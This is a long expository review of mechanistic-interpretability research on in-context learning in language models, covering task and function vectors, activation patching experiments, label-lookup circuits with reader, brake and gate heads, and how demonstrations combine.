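Probe scores stayed flat at the words in the walk, but demonstrations improved the map at the words in the query's example pairs. Matsutani and colleagues found that normalised Dirichlet energy at the words in the pairs fell as the number of demonstrations rose, in four models and on three graphs. Probes trained on the walk also became better at recovering the graph from the pairs. Lepori and colleagues had found that the structure was weak at these words, so demonstrations seem to repair part of that weakness.

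Matsutani and colleagues also compared how much attention went to the walk and how much to the pairs at the position where the model starts its answer. With 16 demonstrations, the walk's share was larger than with none, especially in the middle and later layers. The model evidently draws more on the walk, though it could be using the walk to eliminate words as well as to find their positions.

These two findings suggest that demonstrations help the model connect the pairs with the walk, a more specific explanation than that they move the map to a place where it is easier to use. The erasure experiment can't test this explanation because it altered the hidden states only at the words in the walk. Erasing the graph at the pairs alone would show whether the model needs the stronger map there.

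## Task vectors: moving activations from one prompt to another

The erasure experiments tested whether removing something from a run made the answer worse. Activation patching can instead copy an activation from a few-shot run into a run without demonstrations, to test whether the activation can replace the demonstrations.

### Copying one hidden state

Hendel and colleagues copy the hidden state of the last token. For the task of naming a country's capital, their method works like this:

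1. Write a few-shot prompt that ends with a *dummy query*, a country other than the one the model will have to answer about:

```
Italy -> Rome
Japan -> Tokyo
Peru -> Lima
Kenya ->
```

2. Run the model and save the hidden state at the final arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Start a new run on the zero-shot prompt "France ->".
4. After layer L, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

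The model would now produce "Nairobi" if the saved state only held the answer to its own query, so an output of "Paris" means that the state must carry the task and the later layers must get the country from the word "France". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but this worked badly. They chose L by testing different layers on separate examples, and the best layer was in the middle of the network in every model.

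They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on models released between 2021 and 2023. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B:

| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Last item in a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
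| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Over all 18 tasks, LLaMA 13B's average accuracy was 15% with no demonstrations, 79% with the task vector and 87% with demonstrations. Across models, accuracy with the task vector was about 80–90% of accuracy with demonstrations.

Applying the output matrix directly to a task vector sometimes gives words that describe the task. For the capitals task, LLaMA 13B's top ten words included "capital" and "cities". Pythia 12B's top words were "the", "in", "a" and single letters, but the vector still raised accuracy, so a task vector can work even when its top words don't describe the task.

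### Adding up attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that write the task signal into the last token. For capitals, the steps are:

1. Run many correct few-shot prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make prompts with shuffled labels, such as "Italy -> Tokyo" and "Japan -> Lima", so that the pairs no longer reveal the task.
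3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. If it goes from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's effect is 0.06.
4. Do this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the chosen heads' average outputs for the capital task. The sum is the *function vector*, which one adds to the last token's hidden state in a new prompt.

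The set contains only 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Each model's set is the same for every task, and only the outputs that go into the sum differ.

On six tasks, adding the function vector about a third of the way through the network raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. With shuffled labels, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8% in GPT-J and from 52.3% to 96.5% in Llama 2 70B. These figures include only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector recovers. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers must process it further.

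Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average hidden state of the last token, but GPT-J reached only 9.5% accuracy in the zero-shot setting. This result doesn't count against Hendel and colleagues' method, which overwrites the state instead of adding to it. With that method, GPT-J named 72% of the capitals.

### What a successful transplant shows

Overwriting the arrow's state leaves every hidden state at "France" exactly as it was in the zero-shot run, because "France" comes before the arrow and can't attend to it. LLaMA 13B still got nearly as many capitals right as it did with demonstrations, so a model can do this task with no representation shift at the content tokens, as long as the right signal reaches the last token.

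Such a shift may still have helped build the vector. In the run that produced the vector, the arrow could attend to the dummy query, "Kenya", which could attend to the demonstrations, so some task information may have reached the arrow through "Kenya".

A successful transplant also doesn't prove that the model relies on such a vector when the demonstrations are in its prompt. Hendel and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave the model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for another. With demonstrations of "next letter" and the vector for "uppercase", the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With demonstrations of the past tense and the vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The vector mostly decided the task, even though the demonstrations had already affected the query's words and the later layers could still attend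 to both the demonstrations and those words. But overwriting the arrow's state also deletes any information it held from the demonstrations up to that layer, so the test favored the vector. The experiment also covered only three pairs of simple tasks.

A vector can also match the accuracy of demonstrations without having the same effect on the model's confidence. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if its accuracy is close to few-shot accuracy and higher than zero-shot accuracy. If demonstrations make a model 90% confident that a review is positive, and a task vector makes it 60% confident, the model gives the same answer in both cases, so the difference doesn't affect its accuracy.

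Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, therefore compare the whole distribution over the possible labels. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over queries:

divergence = Σ P(label with demonstrations) × log [P(label with demonstrations) / P(label with vector)]

In the example, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Kwon and colleagues tested four ways of extracting vectors, including the two above, on four classification datasets and two models. Accuracy tended to be higher when the divergence was lower, and the correlation was usually stronger than 0.6 in magnitude.

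They then built a vector that depends on the query. They ran a set of queries with and without demonstrations, measured the shift in the last token's final hidden state for each query, and fitted a matrix that predicts this shift from the zero-shot state. For a new query, they add the predicted shift. Average accuracy across eight datasets and five models was 9.2% higher than with earlier task vectors. This fits the idea that demonstrations move different queries in different ways, which a fixed vector can't imitate. But the new method also differs in where it acts and how it uses data, so the gain may not come entirely from its dependence on the query.

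For classification, *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* offers a reason why few-shot states work in zero-shot runs. Going from no demonstrations to eight raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy by about 80 percentage points. This mainly improved the states' alignment with the output layer's label directions and changed their separability little, as did adding further demonstrations. A few-shot state transplanted into a zero-shot run keeps this alignment.

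The outputs of induction heads can also supply the alignment, and adding them to zero-shot states raised accuracy substantially. Setting the top 10% of induction heads to zero cut few-shot accuracy from 80.57% to 2.50%, while doing the same to random heads left it at 79.13%. Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so the model must have mostly stopped producing labels. For tasks of this kind, much of the information in a task vector may be which words count as answers.

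### How several examples combine

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how individual demonstrations contribute to a function vector. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and three, five or ten demonstrations, and computed a separate function vector for each prompt. To isolate one demonstration's contribution, they let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. They then looked for weights that would rebuild the full vector v from the separate vectors v₁ to vₙ:

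v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights could vary with a demonstration's position in the prompt but had to be the same for every prompt in a batch. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variation. Inserting the rebuilt vectors into zero-shot prompts also recovered most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy.

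Some additivity is automatic because an attention head averages value vectors. If the attention weights and values are fixed, the head's output is a sum with one part for each demonstration. It is less obvious that one weight per position would work for all the chosen heads and all the prompts.

In a normal run, later demonstrations can attend to earlier ones, so the vector for the third may contain information from the first two. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test after blocking attention between the demonstrations, and between the demonstrations and the query's words. The sum still fitted well, which is better evidence that each demonstration contributes its own signal.

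### Why clearer examples count for more

When every example made the task clear, the function-vector heads mostly gave more weight to recent ones. To test whether an example's content also affects its weight, Wang and colleagues mixed clear and ambiguous examples. For instance, "cut -> cut" is ambiguous because it fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go -> went" fits only the past tense.

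In one set of prompts, three of the ten examples were clear. Together they received 32% of the attention when the examples couldn't attend to one another and 61% when they could. An equal split would give them 30%, so nearly all the preference in these prompts came from letting the examples interact. In other cases, clear examples attracted extra attention even when the examples couldn't attend to one another. Replacing the key vectors of ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones removed the preference, so at least part of it depends on the keys.

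Interaction between the examples could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend, which depends on queries and keys, or by changing the values they copy. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by taking the queries and keys from either a normal run or an isolated one, and the values likewise. Suppose the resulting vectors give these accuracies:

| | Isolated values | Normal values |
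|---|---|---|
| Isolated queries and keys | 50% | 52% |
| Normal queries and keys | 62% | 66% |

Using normal queries and keys adds 12 points when the values are isolated and 14 when the values are normal, an average of 13. Using normal values adds 2 points when the queries and keys are isolated and 4 when they are normal, an average of 3. The two averages add up to the full gain of 16 points. In the real experiments, queries and keys usually contributed more than values, and their effect was more consistently positive. Changing the values sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

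On most ambiguous tasks, which examples the attention heads favoured depended more on the other examples than on the query. Replacing the query mainly reduced the total attention to the examples, while replacing the examples disrupted the preference for clear ones. The capitalisation tasks were an exception because the query helped to show which task was meant. These tasks all simply map one word to another, so it remains open whether examples of longer reasoning add up in the same way.

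### Where the signal appears

The task vector comes from the last token, but the model might hold the same signal throughout the prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) checked this in three sizes of Gemma 3. Their prompts put "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. The researchers took hidden states from these formatting tokens and from the line break before "A", and tested each in two ways.

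First, they trained linear classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate at all the formatting tokens after the first full example. Some tasks can be recognised by their vocabulary alone, but accuracy stayed high among tasks that share a vocabulary.

They also copied each state onto the same token in a zero-shot prompt. In most tasks, only copying the state at the colon just before the answer had much effect. Copying the states at other tokens left accuracy close to zero, however many examples the original prompt contained. Many more tokens therefore have states that identify the task than have states that can make the model do it.

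The other states may still contain usable information, since a transplant can also fail because later tokens don't use the information at that position. Li and colleagues tested this by moving a state from the colon after "Q" to the colon after "A". This partly restored the task, even though the state came from before the query. So some usable information is present earlier, but it has an effect only once it reaches the right position.

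In 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors taken from the final colon improved as more examples were added to the prompt, roughly tracking few-shot accuracy. Vectors for the same task also became more similar in Gemma, but they became more varied in some Qwen3 models, so greater similarity isn't a general sign that a model has identified the task.

### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. More examples improved the models' answers, but even with 32 examples, the task vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in every size of Gemma. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks require the model to track intermediate results, which a single state at one layer may not be able to convey.

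When the model had to perform a different task on each of several words, the vector usually helped with only the first answer. Information about the later tasks appeared at the commas between the answers, but inserting only the states from those commas did not restore full performance.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, predicted another kind of failure from theory. They propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from all the original ones. In the simplified transformer they analyse, each demonstration is a pair of vectors, an input x and an output y. The model combines its demonstrations into a matrix, which it then applies to the query:

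W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

With only one blended demonstration, the sum has a single term, W = yxᵀ, so W maps every input to a multiple of y.

Some tasks run in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "A" to "a". To do this for vectors p and q, the matrix W must satisfy both Wp = q and Wq = p. Since W produces only multiples of one vector, p must equal cq for some number c. Then q = Wp = cWq = cp = c²q, so c must be 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore swap two vectors only if they are equal or opposite.

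Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. Each cell below shows the accuracy with demonstrations, followed by the accuracy with the task vector.

| Pair | First to second | Second to first | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, uppercase | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English, French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English, Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
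| Present tense, "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular, plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

In the letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter, but its case was almost random. Across the eight pairs that Dong and colleagues tested, accuracy with the vector was 69–101% of few-shot accuracy in one direction but only 51–67% with both directions mixed. Mixing directions often reduced accuracy with demonstrations too, but it reduced accuracy more with the vector.

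Copying and antonyms were exceptions. The vector reached an accuracy of 0.98 on copying and 0.73 on antonyms, compared with 1.00 and 0.83 for demonstrations. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two cases that the algebra allows, treating an antonym as a change of sign. A simpler explanation for antonyms is that "give the opposite" is one rule that works in both directions, whereas mixed translation requires the model to choose between two rules for each query.

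The idea that a task vector acts like one demonstration, taken literally, also underestimates the vector. In Llama 13B, the vector alone scored 85.2% on grammatical tasks, compared with 56.2% for one real demonstration, and 73.5% on translation, compared with 57.8%. A blend of ten examples may identify the task better than any one of them, which would make the idea consistent with these results but less specific.

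Dong and colleagues inserted a separate vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt, instead of just one vector. With four demonstrations, accuracy on the mixed two-way tasks was 67.2% without inserted vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with five. The small improvement from four extra vectors suggests that having too few vectors is only part of the problem.

*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) trains two vectors and applies them to the tokens' starting vectors, before the first layer. One is applied to the last token and the words that introduce the answer, the other to the rest of the query. Across five language models on Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks, this method outperformed both 15 demonstrations and the earlier task vectors. In a test on flower images, the second vector reduced errors further than the first could alone, so changing the representation of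 the content tokens can help. But the training used correct answers to as many as 256 queries per language task. The result shows what two vectors can make a model do, but provides little evidence about what demonstrations normally do inside it.

### A change of format

Function vectors still work after moderate changes to a prompt's format. Todd and colleagues tried GPT-J's vectors in 20 other templates, with different prefixes and separators, and got an average zero-shot accuracy of 40.0%, compared with 6.2% without them. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When the model had to continue 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, the vector raised the share of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

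Larger changes to the prompt's format can change the vector itself. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

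The low similarity is partly expected, because a multiple-choice answer is a letter and an open answer is a word. The activation at the last token therefore has to lead to a different output even when the relation is the same.

An inserted vector carries the format of the prompts it came from, as well as the relation. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French, ending with "salty". Without an inserted vector, the model gave a 49% probability to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2% to "sweet". An antonym vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French questions made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

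They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, regardless of format. The sum of these heads' outputs, which they call a *concept vector*, raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points when it came from English, French and multiple-choice questions. These heads were mostly different from those behind the function vectors. In each of the four models, the top five heads of each kind did not overlap, and the top 20 had at most four in common.

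Concept vectors transfer best between formats, but they had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts. Function vectors can make the model perform a task without demonstrations, whereas concept vectors could only strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrated.

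## How demonstrations produce an answer: tracing the circuit

A function vector can replace the demonstrations when one rule, such as "give the capital", covers every query. When the labels are arbitrary, the right answer depends on the query, so the model has to link each new sentence to the labels that followed similar sentences. Gao and Gao trace how this happens in the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have learned only to continue text. In their account, the model builds a lookup table inside the prompt and reads from it at the final arrow.

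The four-shot prompt from the first section can serve as an example:

```
The bread was stale and the bill was wrong -> bar
We sang all the way home -> foo
My sister sent flowers this morning -> foo
The train broke down in the rain -> bar
They never answered my letter ->
```

The computation runs roughly as follows:

1. In the middle layers, *writer heads* at each label token attend to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class to the label's hidden state. The first "bar" then holds its own identity and the information that it followed something unpleasant.
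2. At the final arrow, *query heads* attend to the query's words and add the query's class, which is also "unpleasant".
3. *Reader heads* in the upper layers compare the query's class with the classes at the four labels. They attend more to the "bar" tokens than to the "foo" tokens, and copy "bar" into the arrow's state.
4. A separate signal at the arrow indicates that some label has occurred more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy no label.
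5. The last layers turn the copied information into a higher probability for "bar". Meanwhile, *brake heads* lower the probability of the most recent label. Here that is also "bar", so in this prompt they work against the right answer.

### Nats and matched prompts

Gao and Gao score each answer by its margin:

margin = ln [P(correct label) / P(other label)]

The margin is measured in *nats*, the unit of natural logarithms. If "bar" has a probability of 0.6 and "foo" has 0.3, the margin is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At 0 nats the labels are equally likely, and at 2 nats the correct one is 7.4 times as likely as the other. The effect of an intervention is the change it makes to the margin.

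Most of the experiments use two prompts that match token for token except in one respect. The second prompt might swap "foo" and "bar" throughout, or replace one sentence with a sentence of the other class. Activation patching between the two shows how much of the difference in output passes through each activation.

As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by 0.08 nats, and no activation copied from that prompt changed it by more than 0.06 nats. So the answer depends on the class of a demonstration's sentence and hardly on its wording.

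### Labels as values, classes as keys

In Gao and Gao's account, a label token's key encodes the class of the preceding sentence, and its value encodes the identity of the label. The key attracts attention to the token, and attention heads then copy the value.

Swapping the labels throughout the prompt changed the margin by −7.18 nats in Qwen, −5.55 in SmolLM3 and −4.92 in Llama. An average margin that went from about +3.6 to −3.6 would give the Qwen figure. Copying the keys and values of the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole effect, but this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at the labels and information about the labels can reach other positions only through those keys and values. The −7.18 is therefore the size of the effect to be explained, and can't be used to infer how the model produces it.

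A more selective patch, which copied only the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29, accounted for 86% of the effect in Qwen. For the eight readers with the sharpest attention, the values had an effect of −2.16 nats and the keys +0.56 nats.

Changing the class of one sentence gave the reverse pattern. In prompts with six demonstrations it changed Qwen's margin by −2.87 nats, and patching the label tokens in layers 21–29 carried −2.35 of that. Gao and Gao attribute the −2.35 to the keys, but their table of results lists it as a patch of keys and values together. The better evidence comes from the eight sharpest readers, where the keys carried −0.55 nats and the values +0.10. (The two experiments used different prompts, so −2.87 and −7.18 aren't comparable with each other.)

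The evidence for particular writer heads is weaker. About twenty heads do most of the writing, and none accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Removing six heads identified as writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

Some classes, such as the third letter of a word or whether a count is odd or even, never reach the label tokens, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. On one such task, accuracy rose from 50% to 71% when Gao and Gao added the class by hand at both the matching labels and the query. Adding it at only one of those places barely changed accuracy. The later stages can evidently use a class once it is there, though in this test the researchers did the classifying.

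### How the readers divide their attention

A simple formula describes how much attention a reader gives to the labels that match the query:

share = n·a / (n·a + (N − n) + s)

The prompt has *N* label tokens, of which *n* match. A matching label gets *a* times as much attention as a non-matching one, and *s* is the combined weight of the first token and everything else in the prompt.

In the example, N is 4 and n is 2. With a = 4 and s = 10, the matching labels get 8/20, or 40%, of the reader's attention. If s falls to 2, they get 8/12, or 67%. The ratio of attention between matching and non-matching labels is the same in both cases, so s controls how much the head attends to the labels overall, and a controls how strongly it weights the matching ones over the rest.

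With constants fitted separately for each head, the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also predicted attention reasonably well when each class had only one demonstration. Gao and Gao expected a median error below 0.07 for 18 demonstrations, but the errors were 0.15 and 0.13. One head gave the matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. Extra demonstrations seem to share a nearly fixed amount of attention, which the researchers can't yet explain.

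### The repeat signal

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would often be wrong. The models gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

Adding demonstrations also adds evidence, so these figures alone don't show that repetition matters. To test this, Gao and Gao compared four-shot prompts that differ only in their last two labels, such as "foo, bar, bar, foo" and "foo, bar, vex, baz". At Qwen's final arrow, a single direction separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, with average readings of about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they didn't.

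Part of this signal starts in sixteen early heads that attend from a label to earlier copies of the same token. Removing them lowered the reading from +18.3 to −0.3, although it fell only to about +13 in a later test in the same paper. Adding the signal to prompts without repeats reduced three strong readers' preference for the first token over matching labels by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats, and raised their preference for matching over non-matching labels by less than 0.5. In the formula, the signal mainly lowers s, which is why Gao and Gao call it a *gate*.

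How the gate affects the answer is only partly known. Removing the signal from the inputs of twenty readers cancelled between a quarter and a third of the signal's effect on the margin. The gate is weaker in Llama, which still gave a label for 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. In SmolLM3, removing the early heads moved the signal as expected but raised the margin.

Training data may explain why the gate exists. Gao and Gao trained small transformers on a version of the task, and a gate appeared only when prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers, so copying a label from those prompts never helped.

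### Brakes and weak readers

The reader heads attend more to recent labels, which would bias the answer towards the last label. The brake heads counteract this bias. Removing 24 brake heads in Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 nats for removing random heads. It also made the model favour the last label. Even with the brake heads intact, reordering the demonstrations changed the margin by more than one nat in half the prompts.

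Gao and Gao predicted that training on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the brakes, because recency does more harm in such prompts. But the brakes were not stronger after that training. Removing them raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 nats after training on short prompts.

No single reader has much effect. Removing twenty together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing the most important one alone lowered it by only 0.09. One reason is that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

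Weak output is not the only reason the circuit needs many readers. Removing seventeen of the twenty lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare invented words as labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced this drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The removed heads must contribute information that the three lack. In a related test, removing the seven heads with the largest direct effect in the last layers lowered the margin by 0.16 nats, less than the predicted 0.3–0.5, and the uncertainty range included zero.

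### How much the named heads account for

When Gao and Gao changed the class of a sentence, twenty readers carried about 60% of the effect on Qwen's answer (1.08 of 1.80 nats with rare words as labels). The readers carried all of the effect in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama.

A stricter test keeps only the named heads at the final arrow. The researchers replaced the output of every other head there with its output on another prompt that used the same pair of labels. These are the margins for Qwen:

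| Heads kept at the arrow | Rare words as labels | Symbols such as "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

Gao and Gao describe the 79 heads as keeping about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label, but the figures are 59% and 49%. The 189 heads are enough to produce the answer, but they more than double the full model's margin, so they don't reproduce its behavior faithfully. The margin probably grows because many of the omitted heads normally reduce it.

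The rest of the prompt ran normally in this test, so the label tokens already contained whatever the full model had put there. The result therefore confirms only how the model reads the lookup table. The evidence for how the model builds the table comes from the patches at the label tokens.

Qwen's answer also depends on what the label words mean. When the labels were the names of the classes, such as "animal" and "food", its margin was 5.40 nats. When the names were swapped, the margin for the label that matched the demonstrations was 0.35 nats. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87 nats, is the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.52 nats, is the effect of the words' meanings. The effect of the meanings comes mostly from outside the circuit. In Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B parameters, the margin with swapped names rose from −0.03 to 1.05 nats, although even the smallest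 model had readers, brakes and a gate.

### Encoding, merging and retrieving

An earlier paper, *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, by Hakaze Cho and colleagues, describes a similar process in Llama 3 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters, using six sentence-classification datasets with meaningful labels. The model first encodes each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "sentiment:". It then merges that encoding into the label token, and finally retrieves the labels whose texts resemble the query.

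Consistent with Gao and Gao's findings, the heads that merge text into a label do so whether the label is right or wrong, and more than half of the heads that read from the labels don't favour the correct ones.

Cho and colleagues tested each step by blocking the attention it requires, in every layer of Llama 3 8B. Accuracy with four demonstrations was 68.6% before they blocked anything.

| Attention blocked | Change in accuracy (points) |
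|---|---|
| From the token before each demonstration's label to that demonstration's text | −30.6 |
| From the query's last token to the query's text | −28.4 |
| From each label to the token before it | −3.4 |
| From the query's last token to the labels | −10.2 |
| For comparison: no demonstrations at all | −17.9 |

Blocking the same number of random connections lowered performance by less than two points, so every step seems to contribute. But blocking the merging step lowered it by only 3.4 points, which is little for part of a circuit that Cho and colleagues call dominant. With the last step blocked, the model kept almost half of what it had gained from the demonstrations, though it should have lost all of it if this circuit were the only route. Cho and colleagues conclude that other routes run in parallel. One passes from the token before one label to the token before the next, without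 going through the labels.

### Examples that depend on earlier examples

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a circuit is enough by itself. They studied Gemma 2 2B on copying words, capitalising them, putting verbs into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

Their method allows information to flow only between chosen positions. To cut the connection from position A to position B, they replace A's keys and values with ones from a prompt of random words when B attends to A. Other positions that attend to A still get its normal keys and values.

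The simplest circuit, called *parallel*, has three kinds of connection: from each demonstration's input to its answer, from all those answers to the last token, and from the query to the last token. It reached at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on copying, past tenses and sports, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capital cities.

The researchers then let inputs draw on earlier inputs, or answers on earlier answers, depending on the task. With ten demonstrations, these circuits recovered at least 90% of full accuracy on every task, and the same circuits worked in the 9B and 27B models. The added connections mostly carry information about the type of word. In the capitals task, accuracy didn't change when they carried information about other countries, but fell when they carried words that weren't countries. The model seems to represent each example partly as another item in a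 list of countries.

This step mattered more when examples were ambiguous, such as the verb "put" in the past-tense task. When seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous, the full model still scored 95%, while the parallel circuit scored 56%, down from 93% on ordinary prompts. A circuit with many more connections between examples scored 89.9%.

Replacing the ambiguous examples' activations with ones from a prompt in which every example was clear, or every one ambiguous, had little effect on accuracy. This suggests that the model doesn't rely much on the clear examples changing how it represents the ambiguous ones. Replacing the clear examples' activations reduced accuracy drastically, even when the new ones came from a prompt with only clear examples. The clear examples' activations must therefore contain something that depends on the ambiguous examples around them, and this allows the clear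 examples to outweigh the misleading majority. Wang and colleagues found that clear examples attract more attention when examples can interact, which suggests one way this could happen.

### Where the accounts agree

In all three accounts, the model gathers information about each demonstration at its label or answer and later moves it to the last token. The writers in Gao and Gao's account attend directly from a label to its sentence, and Bakalova and colleagues likewise found that the punctuation in between is largely unnecessary. That would explain why blocking the merging step hurt performance so little in Cho and colleagues' study, although the studies used different prompt formats.

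The studies seem to disagree about whether the last token attends more to demonstrations that resemble the query. In the two studies of sentence labelling, it does. But when Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or queries behind this attention with ones from other valid prompts, accuracy hardly changed. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Every pair of a country and its capital illustrates the same rule, so it doesn't matter which pair the model attends to. In two-class labelling, a head that attended equally to all the labels would copy "foo" and "bar" equally.

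Gao and Gao don't report the kind of interaction between examples that Bakalova and colleagues found, but their test of the named heads couldn't have detected it. The test left the label tokens intact, along with any information those tokens contained from earlier demonstrations.

### Tasks that a label lookup cannot do

Retrieving a label works only if the answer is already in the prompt. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies a task in which models must infer an arithmetic operation from examples. For example, "3 ? 4 = 7" shows that the operation is addition, so the answer to "5 ? 6" is 11, which no demonstration contains.

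Across this task and another with invented words, making one demonstration follow a different rule reduced accuracy by an average of 16 points, even though the correct demonstrations outnumbered it. When Qwen3-4B changed from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the different rule 81% of the time. Probes could read both rules from the early and middle layers, but the model's predictions didn't clearly favour either until the late layers. Masking a few heads that were sensitive to the inconsistent demonstration improved accuracy by more than 10%. The brakes in Gao and Gao's circuit deal with the order of labels, and no part of that circuit weighs one rule against another.

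For tasks that apply a relation, such as one between a subject and a fact about it, evidence suggests that a small share of the model's dimensions carries the relation. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), patching 68–73 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B's residual stream restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost on corrupted prompts, while patching all the other dimensions restored none. This shows where the information about the relation is, but not how the model applies it. The three circuits also don't cover longer reasoning, instructions or, in Gao and Gao's case, choosing among many classes.

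### How much of the query changes

Whether the lookup needs a changed representation of the query has a different answer for the query's own words than for the final arrow.

To study the query's class, Gao and Gao replaced the query with a sentence of the other class, which lowered Qwen's margin by 1.33 nats. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 carried 40% of this effect at the arrow. Of their output, the *query code*, 64% lies within the space of directions that the readers use for matching, compared with 4% for a random space of the same size, although the code does not closely align with any single reader's direction. The query code is nearly perpendicular to the direction that stores the class at the label tokens, so the model represents the same class differently in the two places.

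This experiment varies the query but keeps the demonstrations fixed, so it can't show how far the code depends on the demonstrations. Indirect evidence suggests that the basic classification doesn't depend on them. Two other heads of the same kind gave 79% and 59% of their attention to the query's words. And when the model didn't already represent a class in a linearly readable form, adding demonstrations never made that class usable.

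*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* compared zero-shot and eight-shot hidden states at the last token and found only a small difference in how separable the classes were, which also suggests that demonstrations add little to the classification. Removing previous-token heads reduced that separability and cut accuracy from 80.57% to 33.11%, so the classification is necessary even if demonstrations add little to it. But the researchers trained a new classifier for each condition. The classes could be equally separable in both conditions but along different directions, and the parts of the model that read these states might be able to use only one of those directions.

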